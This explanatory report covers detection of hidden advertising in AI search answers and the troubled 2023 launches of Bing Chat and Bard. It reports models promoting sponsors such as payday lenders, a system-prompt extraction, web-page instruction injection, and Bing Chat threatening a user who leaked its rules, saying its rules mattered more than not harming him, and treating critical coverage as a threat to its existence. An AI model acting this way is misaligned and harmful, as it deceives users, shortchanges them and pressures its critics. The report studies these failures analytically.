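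Software can also look for unlabeled ads. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained several detectors on AI search answers, some with ads that language models had inserted. They then had newer models write subtler ads. The best detector found 99.8% of the original ads and 98.9% of the subtle ones that gave factual reasons to buy. A much smaller detector, of the sort that could run easily on a phone, found 91.4% and 43.0% respectively.

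Even the best detector could produce mostly false alarms if hidden ads were rare. It wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean answers, which mattered little in a test where almost a third of the answers contained ads. But if only one answer in 1,000 contained a hidden ad, the detector would flag about two clean answers for every ad it caught.

These detectors also look for a particular product or advertiser in the text. They wouldn't catch the chatbot that mentioned treadmills more often, because each of its answers would look normal.

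### User prompts and training

Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by changing their prompts. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the traveller's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models, and neither OpenAI model made any.

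The paper's title attributes most of the effect to the table, but the request also told the model to choose by price. A prompt without a table that asked for the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rate to 2.4%, so the price rule could explain most of the effect. Asking the model to ignore instructions about sponsors lowered the rate to 3.7%, while asking it to act as an independent adviser left the rate at 20.1%.

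A price rule works well for two similar flights, but someone buying a mattress may not know what to ask for. A table also can't include a cheaper mattress that the system never retrieved, and the request helps only people who already suspect a problem. Maier and colleagues point out that it offers little to a person in financial trouble, who can't shop around for loans.

Training could protect people who don't know the trick. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted payday lenders, although other models given the same instructions did so most of the time. But models that behaved well in one situation didn't reliably do so in others. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service after solving the maths problem, yet it promoted payday lenders in 71% of trials, and Claude rarely told travellers about the sponsorship.

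Larger models favoured sponsors less than smaller ones did in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, but more in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Most of the models in these studies are no longer current, so developers and operators would need to test the new ones.

Ordinary measures of quality could easily miss the problem. People in Salvi and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page, even when the chatbot was persuading them. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to include ads lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. A developer that trained on satisfaction and test scores could therefore reward a persuasive model without meaning to. A better method would be to run the same request with and without a sponsor, and penalise the model whenever the user got a worse deal with the sponsor.

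## The launches of Bing Chat and Bard in early 2023

When Microsoft and Google first offered chat models to the public for searching the web, both companies showed wrong answers in their demonstrations, and Microsoft's chatbot insulted and threatened some of the people testing it. These problems had little to do with sponsors.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it within two months. Google responded with Bard, a chatbot that ran on a small version of its conversational language model, LaMDA. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) announced on 6 February that "trusted testers" would get Bard first and the public would get it within weeks.

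On 7 February, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, launched what it called the new Bing. The new Bing showed AI summaries beside the search results and added a chat window, Bing Chat. Anyone could try some sample queries, but full access required joining a waiting list.

### Errors in both demonstrations

In a promotional clip, Google showed Bard answering a question about which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries to share with a nine-year-old. Bard suggested that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first ones in 2004.

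Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google gave a presentation about its AI plans. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* also attributes the fall to the presentation, which left out how and when Google would build the chatbot into search, so the error probably caused only part of the loss. Google's spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers.

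Bing's errors were worse, but hardly anyone noticed them for about a week. Then, in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (dkb.blog, 2023), the independent researcher Dmitri Brereton compared Microsoft's demonstration with its sources. Microsoft had asked Bing to summarise the clothing company Gap's quarterly results and compare them with its competitor Lululemon's.

| Figure | Bing's answer | Company's own report |
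|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap, sales forecast | Growth in the low double digits | A mid-single-digit fall |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Bing also criticised a pet vacuum cleaner for its noise, weak suction and short cord. The article it cited mentioned none of these faults and described a cordless model. A corded version has the same name, so Bing may have confused the two.

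*Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) reports that CNN found more citations to pages that lacked the cited information. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview and needed feedback to correct them. But feedback depends on users noticing the mistakes. In the first week, testers gave a thumbs up to 71% of the answers they rated, and Microsoft had apparently not noticed the wrong figures in its own demonstration.

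### Hostile conversations

On 8 February, a Stanford student got Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt. The prompt referred to the chatbot by an internal code name, Sydney, and included an instruction not to disclose it. Microsoft confirmed a few days later that the prompt was genuine.

Testers soon shared strange conversations. When one asked about showings of the new *Avatar* film, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022. NPR (2023) reported that the chatbot called Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press journalist, ugly and short, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

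The best-known conversation with Bing Chat took place on 14 February and lasted two hours. *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes how the chatbot produced fantasies about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. After about an hour, it wrote that its name was Sydney and that it loved Roose, a New York Times columnist. When he replied that he was happily married, it wrote that he and his wife didn't love each other. He changed the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave sensible advice with links, then went back to declaring its love.

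Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that these were "a handful of examples" among by then a million testers. On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day.

### GPT-4 and the public release of both chatbots

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The same day, Mehdi confirmed that Bing had been running on a version of it customised for search, according to Neowin's *Yes, Microsoft's Bing Chat is already using OpenAI's GPT-4* (2023). Until then, Microsoft had said only that the model was "next-generation" and more powerful than ChatGPT. People who compared Bing Chat with ChatGPT in February had therefore been comparing two different models. Microsoft opened the chatbot to everyone in the week of GPT-4's release.

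On 21 March, Google opened sign-ups for Bard to the public in the United States and Britain. The company was much more open about errors than it had been in February. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* warned that Bard could present false information confidently, and included an example in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation from the start.

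In March 2023, Bard was on its own website, separate from Google's ordinary search page, whereas Microsoft had put Bing Chat next to the search box. Google described Bard as a complement to Search and gave it a "Google it" button for checking answers.

### How Bing Chat worked

Microsoft's system, Prometheus, was mostly a set of techniques for connecting OpenAI's model to Bing's search engine, though Microsoft also called it a model. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* describes the main steps.

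One of Microsoft's suggested questions was whether an Ikea Klippan loveseat would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey. A component called Bing Orchestrator turned questions like this into search queries, perhaps one for the size of the sofa and another for the space in the van. It could write further queries as results came in. Prometheus then passed the results to GPT-4, which wrote the answer. Prometheus also added citations and any relevant Bing features, such as a weather forecast.

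According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), GPT-4 received the user's latest message, the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results. The system prompt contained instructions to base answers on those results and to follow Microsoft's principles.

Separate programs called classifiers checked messages and replies for harmful content. They could block a reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. They didn't always act in time. In Roose's conversation, the chatbot wrote about engineering a deadly virus, and the filter seems to have deleted the message only after it appeared on screen.

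Because the rules reached GPT-4 in the same input as the conversation and the web pages, they could lose influence to either.

### Why Bing Chat turned hostile

There are four main explanations, and Microsoft publicly supported two of them.

| Proposed cause | Where the explanation comes from |
|---|---|
| Long conversations weakened the instructions | Microsoft, as its belief |
| Users provoked the model | Microsoft, as its belief |
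| Post-training was unfinished | Outsiders, by comparison with ChatGPT |
| The model read news about itself | Outsiders, from the conversations |

In a 15 February post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said the problem occurred in conversations of 15 or more questions. The company believed that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering.

In a long conversation, the rules could also become a small share of the model's input. As a rough calculation, suppose the system prompt is 1,000 words long and each exchange adds 150. Ignoring search results, the rules make up 87% of the input after one exchange, 31% after 15 and 10% after 60. The input also includes the model's earlier replies, and a language model tends to continue patterns in its input, so after several declarations of love, another becomes likely.

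Roose's conversation fits this explanation, since the declarations began after about an hour. But length can't explain the chatbot's threat to Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the leaked rules. When he simply asked for its opinion of him, it found his post through a web search and wrote that its rules were "more important than not harming you". In early March, when conversations were capped at six turns, Microsoft announced that it had improved behaviour that made some replies seem "defensive or adversarial". If such replies were still appearing after the cap, shortening conversations had not been enough.

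Microsoft's second explanation was that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. Roose's transcript supports this. He described the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot replied that it might not have one, or that its shadow self might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules. Roose repeated those wishes and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible". It then wrote that it wanted to see images, break its rules and be alive. Because Roose had asked it to speak as a hidden dark side, the passage is poor evidence that the model had secret desires.

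Provocation explains what came later less convincingly, because the chatbot kept declaring its love after Roose objected and changed the subject. It began insulting O'Brien after he asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug on it, according to a broadcast transcript from GPB. His question was pointed, but it contained no personal abuse for the model to copy.

The third explanation is that the model had too little post-training. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic outputs and that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to remove those guardrails. But Microsoft had said at the launch that Bing ran on a newer model than ChatGPT. It is at least as likely that Microsoft removed nothing and the early version of GPT-4 had not yet had equivalent training.

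Weak post-training would help explain why long or provocative conversations had such dramatic effects, since post-training is supposed to keep a model's behaviour stable when a user pushes it. The evidence for this is indirect. ChatGPT had many more users and a reputation for being less argumentative, which suggests that a chat model of that period didn't have to behave like Sydney, although a different model or system prompt could also account for the contrast. Most of the safeguards Microsoft described in April also worked from outside the model, through search results, instructions, filters and usage limits.

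The last explanation depends on search. Early in Roose's conversation, the chatbot wrote that "hackers" had tricked it into revealing its instructions. Roose had mentioned that its code name was widely reported, but not how the instructions had leaked, so the chatbot probably got that detail from the web. In a conversation with the AP, it wrote that the agency's reporting on its mistakes threatened its existence. If a model's instructions are addressed to Sydney and its searches return articles about an unstable chatbot of that name, it might well continue in that character, and every new article would give it more material.

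But news coverage can't have started the problem, because a user of a test version had complained about similar messages in November 2022, months before the public launch. News coverage also doesn't explain why the chatbot declared its love for Roose, since his own article made that behaviour famous.

The most plausible account combines these explanations, because a model with weak post-training would be easier to lead astray through long conversations, leading questions or strange web pages. Microsoft did not publish an experiment that separated these causes. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love.

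### Which failures were specific to search

A chat model without web access could also have insulted a journalist, declared its love for a user, revealed its system prompt, or invented a plausible fact about a telescope or a houseplant. Microsoft had released a chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and shut it down after it began producing racist posts.

Adding search to a chatbot introduced failures that involved outside sources. Bing invented a fault in a vacuum cleaner, as an ordinary chatbot might, but also cited an article for it. It got figures wrong when summarising a company's financial report, even though the correct ones were available.

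Access to current web pages also made the hostile conversations more personal. Without it, the model could hardly have identified von Hagen as someone who had published its rules a few days earlier, and would have had no basis for treating him as an enemy.

Putting the chatbot in a search engine changed what users could reasonably expect from it. Roose had set out to explore its limits, while someone looking up film times only wanted the answer. Fortune (2023) noted that the early testers included both kinds of user.

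### What shorter conversations fixed

Microsoft began relaxing Bing Chat's usage limits within days. Digital Trends (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* covered the increases that spring.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 |
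| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 2 June | 30 | 300 |

The first cap was a sensible emergency measure. Microsoft had found the trouble in conversations of 15 or more questions, so a limit of five left a wide margin. The cap ruled out two-hour conversations like Roose's, and clearing the conversation after five turns also removed any provocation or strange replies that had built up.

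In the post announcing the cap, part of its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If a million testers had each held one conversation, that would still be about 10,000 long conversations. Mehdi's "handful" counted only the disturbing conversations Microsoft knew about, and far more could have been at risk of becoming disturbing.

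The cap also ended harmless conversations. Microsoft had promoted the chat window for planning trips and choosing televisions, tasks in which people refine their request several times. A traveller who had settled the dates, budget and hotel might have to start again before reaching the restaurants. At first, ordinary Bing searches also counted towards the daily chat limit. In *The new Bing and Edge*, the post that raised the cap to six, Microsoft promised to fix this. The chatbot also began answering many questions by saying it preferred not to continue the conversation, and some users complained that it had become useless.

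In early March, Microsoft let users choose from three styles: Precise, Balanced and Creative. By April it was also testing the chatbot with simulated conversations, in which a program played the user and GPT-4 labelled harmful content. In June it raised the limit to 30 turns per conversation, twice the length at which it had first reported trouble. By then it was presumably relying on other improvements to control long conversations, but it didn't publish a comparison showing which ones worked.

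Microsoft's cap on conversation length did not prevent errors within a single answer. Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism, tested Bing on news questions and found important mistakes in its confident answers, including the wrong date for a train derailment in Ohio. Willison (2023) highlighted these findings the day after Microsoft introduced the cap. Hidden instructions on a web page could also still mislead the model on the first turn. Narayanan called it "disingenuous" to suggest that Bing Chat's failures were only a matter of tone, since the chatbot could also defame people.

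Microsoft separately planned to reduce factual errors by giving the model four times as much text from search results, especially for questions about figures in financial reports. The need was clear in March, when a user complained that Bing claimed to have read long web pages but made up what came after the first page or so. According to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin replied that a longer context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once, was coming.

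Missing text may explain some of the invented figures in the Gap summary, but not all of the errors. Bing copied Gap's gross margin of 37.4% correctly but described it as adjusted for certain costs, when the adjusted figure was 38.7%. In April, Microsoft acknowledged that the chatbot could still add information that its sources didn't contain, and that this seemed especially likely with financial data, calculations, exact dates and prices.

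## Whether competition in search led to safety shortcuts

Microsoft capped Bing Chat's conversations ten days after launching it, and Google opened Bard to the public with a warning that it could be wrong. Many critics thought both companies had launched too soon because each feared losing ground in search. For that explanation to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Small shifts in search share were worth billions of dollars.
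2. The prospect of those shifts made the companies launch sooner.
3. To launch sooner, they skipped or shortened safety steps they knew about.
4. Without the rivalry, they would have taken those steps.

The first is well supported. The fourth is mostly guesswork.

### The value of a point of search share

On the day Microsoft launched the new Bing, one of its finance executives told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year in revenue. Google then handled about 93% of the world's searches and Bing about 3%, according to the analytics firm StatCounter. Five more points of the advertising market would have brought Microsoft about $10 billion a year. Microsoft invested the same amount in OpenAI in early 2023, according to Roach's *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

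Google spent even more each year to keep its position in search, paying distributors such as phone makers and browser companies tens of billions of dollars to be their exclusive default search engine. That figure comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly.

So executives had good reason to think that search share was valuable, but it was less clear whether chatbots could shift it. MLex quotes Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 finding that no witness at the liability trial had described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines. That trial took place in autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Google would have gained from such testimony, because a company looks less like a monopolist if a new technology is about to overtake it. Either the alarm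 of the previous winter had faded or it had always been about the more distant future.

### How far rivalry set the launch dates

The case is easier to make for Google, because it had held similar systems back for years. It announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today. Google presented LaMDA, the model behind Bard, in May 2021 but did not let the public try it until August 2022, and then only in restricted demonstrations.

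Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in December Google's leaders declared a "code red". Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives who review its advanced technology that Pichai was pushing hard for a release, and asked them to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who led the company's Responsible Innovation group, later summarised his message for her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Google announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release and opened it to the public six weeks later. Such a sudden change is hard to explain without the rivalry.

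ChatGPT, the product that caused the alarm, was not a search engine and did not search the web at the time. Employees at Meta, which had no search business to protect, also circulated memos that winter urging faster approval of AI products, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Some of the pressure therefore came from a wider race to release AI products. Google had an extra reason to hurry, because people might take their questions to ChatGPT instead.

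Microsoft's plans predated ChatGPT. Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. ChatGPT may still have added urgency. Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't Ready* relays a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that some Microsoft employees worried ChatGPT was stealing Bing's "thunder".

In March 2023, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that worrying about problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes with a lead of only weeks. The email shows the mood at Microsoft, but it can't explain the timing of Bing Chat's launch, which had already happened in February.

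In launch week, Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance". His remarks mean that Microsoft welcomed a faster race and was not simply reacting to one, but they are not an admission that it cut corners.

### Microsoft's tests in India and OpenAI's warning

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. In November 2022, a tester complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had turned rude and written, "You are irrelevant and doomed." The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* describes a second tester who had access from December to early January and received a string of insults ending with "You are human, and I am bot."

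A customer service representative replied to the first complaint by asking whether it was about Bing. After the public launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reports that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. Microsoft had tested the chatbot but failed to read the results, so an extra month of testing would have helped only if somebody had been reading the complaints.

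The other problem in India was more serious. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users there in 2022 without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft had at first denied using GPT-4 in India but later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In 2023, Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if the board did so only after the Indian test had begun.

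A month later Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified similarly in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but worried about the precedent, since a company that skips a review for a fairly safe model may skip it for a dangerous one. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned OpenAI's change from its original non-profit form, so it doesn't undermine Campbell's account, and Microsoft had already conceded the main fact.

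Some details remain unclear. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test, but its leaders didn't know about it. Both can be true only if more junior staff gave the advice. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes the passage in which an employee asked board member Tasha McCauley whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

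Microsoft's failure to complete the review is the clearest case of a skipped safety step at either company, but ChatGPT may have had nothing to do with it. Users in India were complaining before ChatGPT came out, and if GPT-4 was behind those complaints, Microsoft had already skipped the review by then. Competition could still have been the reason, since Microsoft had long wanted to catch up with Google.

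According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI also warned Microsoft before the public launch that hurrying the model into Bing without further training was risky, and advised the company to slow down. One of OpenAI's main worries was that the chatbot would give inaccurate or bizarre replies. The warning is better evidence that Bing Chat's post-training was unfinished than the comparison with ChatGPT is, and it means Microsoft had heard about the problem from the people who built the model.

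The story's sources were anonymous, though, and it made OpenAI look prudent at Microsoft's expense. By June 2023 the two companies were sometimes pitching to the same customers. OpenAI had not been especially cautious itself, since Altman had released ChatGPT without telling the board.

Some of Microsoft's own ethics staff had also raised concerns in 2022, arguing that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes made things up. That October, Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team, and Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023, about five weeks after the launch. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Because the remaining members worked on Bing, breaking up the team is weaker evidence of a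 shortcut than the missing review in India.

### Google's faster reviews and the objections to Bard

In January 2023 Google proposed a "green lane" that would shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that its standards also changed. Google scores products on several measures of readiness. At a meeting in December 2022, Gennai told her group that child safety still had to reach 100%, but that 80 or 85% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch, instead of the usual 99%.

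Employees who tried Bard before its release found it unreliable. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba advice could kill. In February an employee posted a note that read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", which nearly 7,000 people viewed.

In March, two reviewers from Gennai's team recommended blocking the launch. People familiar with the process say Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai says that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she added risks to the document and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch.

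In both accounts, the reviewers thought Bard was not ready and Google launched it anyway. The accounts differ on whether the reviewers had the right to stop the launch. Bloomberg's sources described most of Google's ethics reviews as voluntary, so the company may not have broken any rule. Google made its own staff's review count for less by calling Bard an experiment.

Bloomberg's report relies on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers, and the Times's on 15 people from Google and Microsoft. Some may have been bitter, since Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in January, including at least three on the responsible AI team. Other employees told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. They seem to have been right about hostile behaviour. Although Google shortened the review, it limited the length of conversations from the first day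 and kept Bard off its results page, two precautions that Microsoft had not taken.

### A launch game with invented payoffs

A simple game can show how two companies might both launch too early even if both would rather wait. In this invented example, each company starts with 10 points. A company that launches before the other takes 5 points of business from it, and any company that launches early loses 3 points to embarrassing faults and repairs. In each cell, Microsoft's total comes first.

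| | Google waits | Google launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft waits | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| Microsoft launches early | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If Google waits, Microsoft gets 12 by launching early and 10 by waiting. If Google launches early, Microsoft gets 7 by launching early and 5 by waiting. Microsoft does better by launching early in either case, and so does Google. They both end up with 7, although they would have had 10 each if both had waited.

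Launching early pays whenever

*business won by being first > cost of the faults*

which gives two ways to remove the problem. If courts or regulators made faults cost 6 points, a company launching alone would get 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 and would do better to wait. If users could switch so easily that being first won only 2 points, it would get 10 + 2 − 3 = 9, with the same result. A small change may achieve nothing, since raising the cost of faults from 3 to 4 still leaves both companies launching early. The third way is a rule that neither may launch before passing the same test. The companies could agree on a delay themselves, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products might break antitrust law.

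The game also suggests why Google changed course. A company that people trust for accurate information has more to lose from a bad chatbot. If faults would have lost Google 6 points, it would have waited whatever Microsoft did. ChatGPT made waiting look more harmful. Google's leaders also decided, according to Bloomberg's sources, that the public might forgive a product's flaws if the company called it an experiment. If that label reduced the loss from faults from 6 points to 4, launching would become the better choice even with the same 5 points at stake.

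The payoffs fit Microsoft less well, because Nadella's remarks suggest that he preferred a race to mutual waiting. The Decoder argues that Microsoft had almost nothing to lose, since costly AI answers would reduce Google's profits from search. If that reduction was worth an extra 4 points to Microsoft when both launched early, Microsoft would get 11 points from the race and 10 from mutual waiting. No voluntary agreement to wait would then appeal to it, and only an outside rule or greater losses from faults would make it wait.

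*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyses a far more dangerous contest, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*, and the fastest team wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing.

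Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower holds back as long as

*s ≤ Δ / e*

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises the level it can maintain to 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams or letting them learn more about each other's capabilities can increase the danger.

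A bad search chatbot harms mainly its users and its maker, and the maker can withdraw or repair it. The stakes in 2023 were therefore lower than in the model, but the effect of a narrow lead still applies. Google could hold back LaMDA while it believed that nobody else had a comparable product ready for the public, and the release of ChatGPT quickly ended that belief.

### What might have happened without the rivalry

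Google's record before ChatGPT is the best available evidence for the fourth premise. With no rival product on the market, Google kept Meena and LaMDA from general release. But it had other reasons to hold them back, including protecting its reputation and advertising income. A former employee also told Bloomberg that bureaucracy made it hard for engineers to get access to the company's most advanced models.

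Delaying a release also does not by itself make a product safe. Google had been working on LaMDA for about two years when its employees found Bard giving lethal advice on scuba diving. With less competition, Google might have held the chatbot back longer without fixing it. That would have protected users from the bad answers only by keeping Bard from them entirely.

Microsoft and Google had also made serious mistakes without pressure from competitors. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that posted racist messages, when no competitor was threatening to win the search market with a chatbot. Google pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, between December 2020 and February 2021. More than a dozen current and former employees described that as a turning point for ethics work at the company.

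*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, examines how AI companies can make promises of caution believable, mainly by taking steps that require a sacrifice. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months and published an account of its risks, but the paper argues that ChatGPT's release had already undercut this show of caution by setting off a rush in which competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, gave up an early lead by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar.

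Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had inside knowledge but was also involved in the company's internal disputes. Her paper's account of the rush fits the reports from inside Google. Anthropic's example is harder to apply to the fourth premise. It shows that a company with competitors can still choose to wait, so rivalry alone didn't force anyone to launch. But Anthropic had no search business to defend, and it released Claude in March 2023, when holding it back would no longer have kept such chatbots from the public.

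Rivalry probably explains why Google launched Bard when it did. The evidence that either company would otherwise have built a safer chatbot is thin.

### The case for launching early

Both companies limited access at first, Microsoft with a waiting list for Bing Chat and Google with a sign-up for Bard. A small first stage protects the public only if the company learns from it before starting the next one. Limited access is a good defence of Bard's launch, given Google's other precautions, but a weaker defence of Bing Chat's, which had a million testers within about ten days. The Indian users who tried GPT-4 reportedly didn't know they were doing so.

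Microsoft also reacted fast once the hostile conversations became public. But since a cap on conversation length took only days to introduce, Microsoft could have added one before launch. It could have started with a low limit and raised it gradually without knowing exactly when conversations went wrong.

In a more ambitious defence, Nadella told Wired that Microsoft had worked on a "safety harness" before the launch. He said laboratory work could never be enough, because developers have to align a model "in the world and not in some simulation". This argument has some merit, because rare faults need many conversations to show up. If one conversation in 10,000 turned hostile, a laboratory test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of finding a case, while a trial of 50,000 would have a 99% chance.

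That argument supports a trial with thousands of people, far fewer than a million. It also doesn't excuse the faults that testers had already reported. Hostile replies had appeared in India, and OpenAI had warned about bizarre ones. Finding the false figures in Microsoft's demonstration didn't require a public trial either, since anyone could have compared them with Gap's own report.

The last defence is that the launches did little recorded harm. Bing Chat upset some people and insulted others, but no death or serious injury is known to have followed from either launch. This should count for a lot in judging what the companies did in 2023, and it is consistent with Campbell's opinion that the model was not very dangerous. However, nobody was counting the people who believed a wrong answer, and a low toll from a weak model is little evidence of what the same habits would do with a stronger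 one. In *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023), Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, drew a similar lesson from Tay, that Microsoft had to get serious about safety. He credited that safety work with letting the company launch Bing Chat with confidence.

### What the rush gained

Microsoft gained very little search share. According to StatCounter, Bing's share of searches worldwide rose from about 3% at the start of 2023 to 3.4% at the end. If its share of search advertising grew by the same amount, the gain was worth about $800 million a year, based on Microsoft's estimate of $2 billion per percentage point. In 2025, Bing had about 4% of searches and Google had slightly less than 90%. Constellation Research's *US v. Google ruling* quotes Mehta's September 2025 conclusion: "No existing rival has wrested market share from Google."

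By June 2023, ChatGPT had nearly twice as many daily search sessions as Bing, according to figures the Wall Street Journal cited from the analytics firm YipitData. Microsoft shared in that success as OpenAI's investor and supplier. In October, Meyer (2023) judged in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* that Microsoft's bet on AI was paying off handsomely, but the payoff was not a larger share of search.

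Google came last of the three but lost little as a result. The court found that AI Overviews had strengthened Google's position, raising the number of search queries by 1.5 to 2%, as Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* notes. Schillace's belief that the first company wins was therefore a poor forecast for search. OpenAI's lead in chatbots fits it better, though Google's later Gemini app has also drawn a huge audience. In the terms of the game, executives seem to have greatly overestimated how much business they would win by being first, and took risks to win it.

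### Later launches

Google took more time with its next big launch, testing an early form of AI Overviews on volunteers for about a year before releasing them to the American public in May 2024. The advice about glue and rocks still appeared within two weeks. Google again started with volunteers when it launched AI Mode in March 2025, then opened it to everyone in the United States about two months later, and neither product behaved anything like Sydney.

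The final step in each case was still large, from volunteers to the general public. Google hasn't published an error rate for Overviews on real searches, so outsiders can't tell whether it waits for errors to fall before widening access. The year of testing didn't prevent the 2024 failures, perhaps because volunteers who expect an experiment ask different questions from people who want a search result.

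Deadlines have continued to limit the time for safety tests outside search. Before launching its GPT-4o model in May 2024, OpenAI knew it would have little time for testing. It rehearsed the tests in advance and planned to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming, according to the company's account in the Sun Journal. That fallback was a safeguard because it would have let OpenAI keep its launch date without ignoring the test results.

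The joint safety board came up again in Musk's lawsuit. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Her testimony concerned OpenAI's own release, not a search engine. It suggests that the temptation to skip a review continued after the Indian test, but it doesn't establish that the model was released without review.

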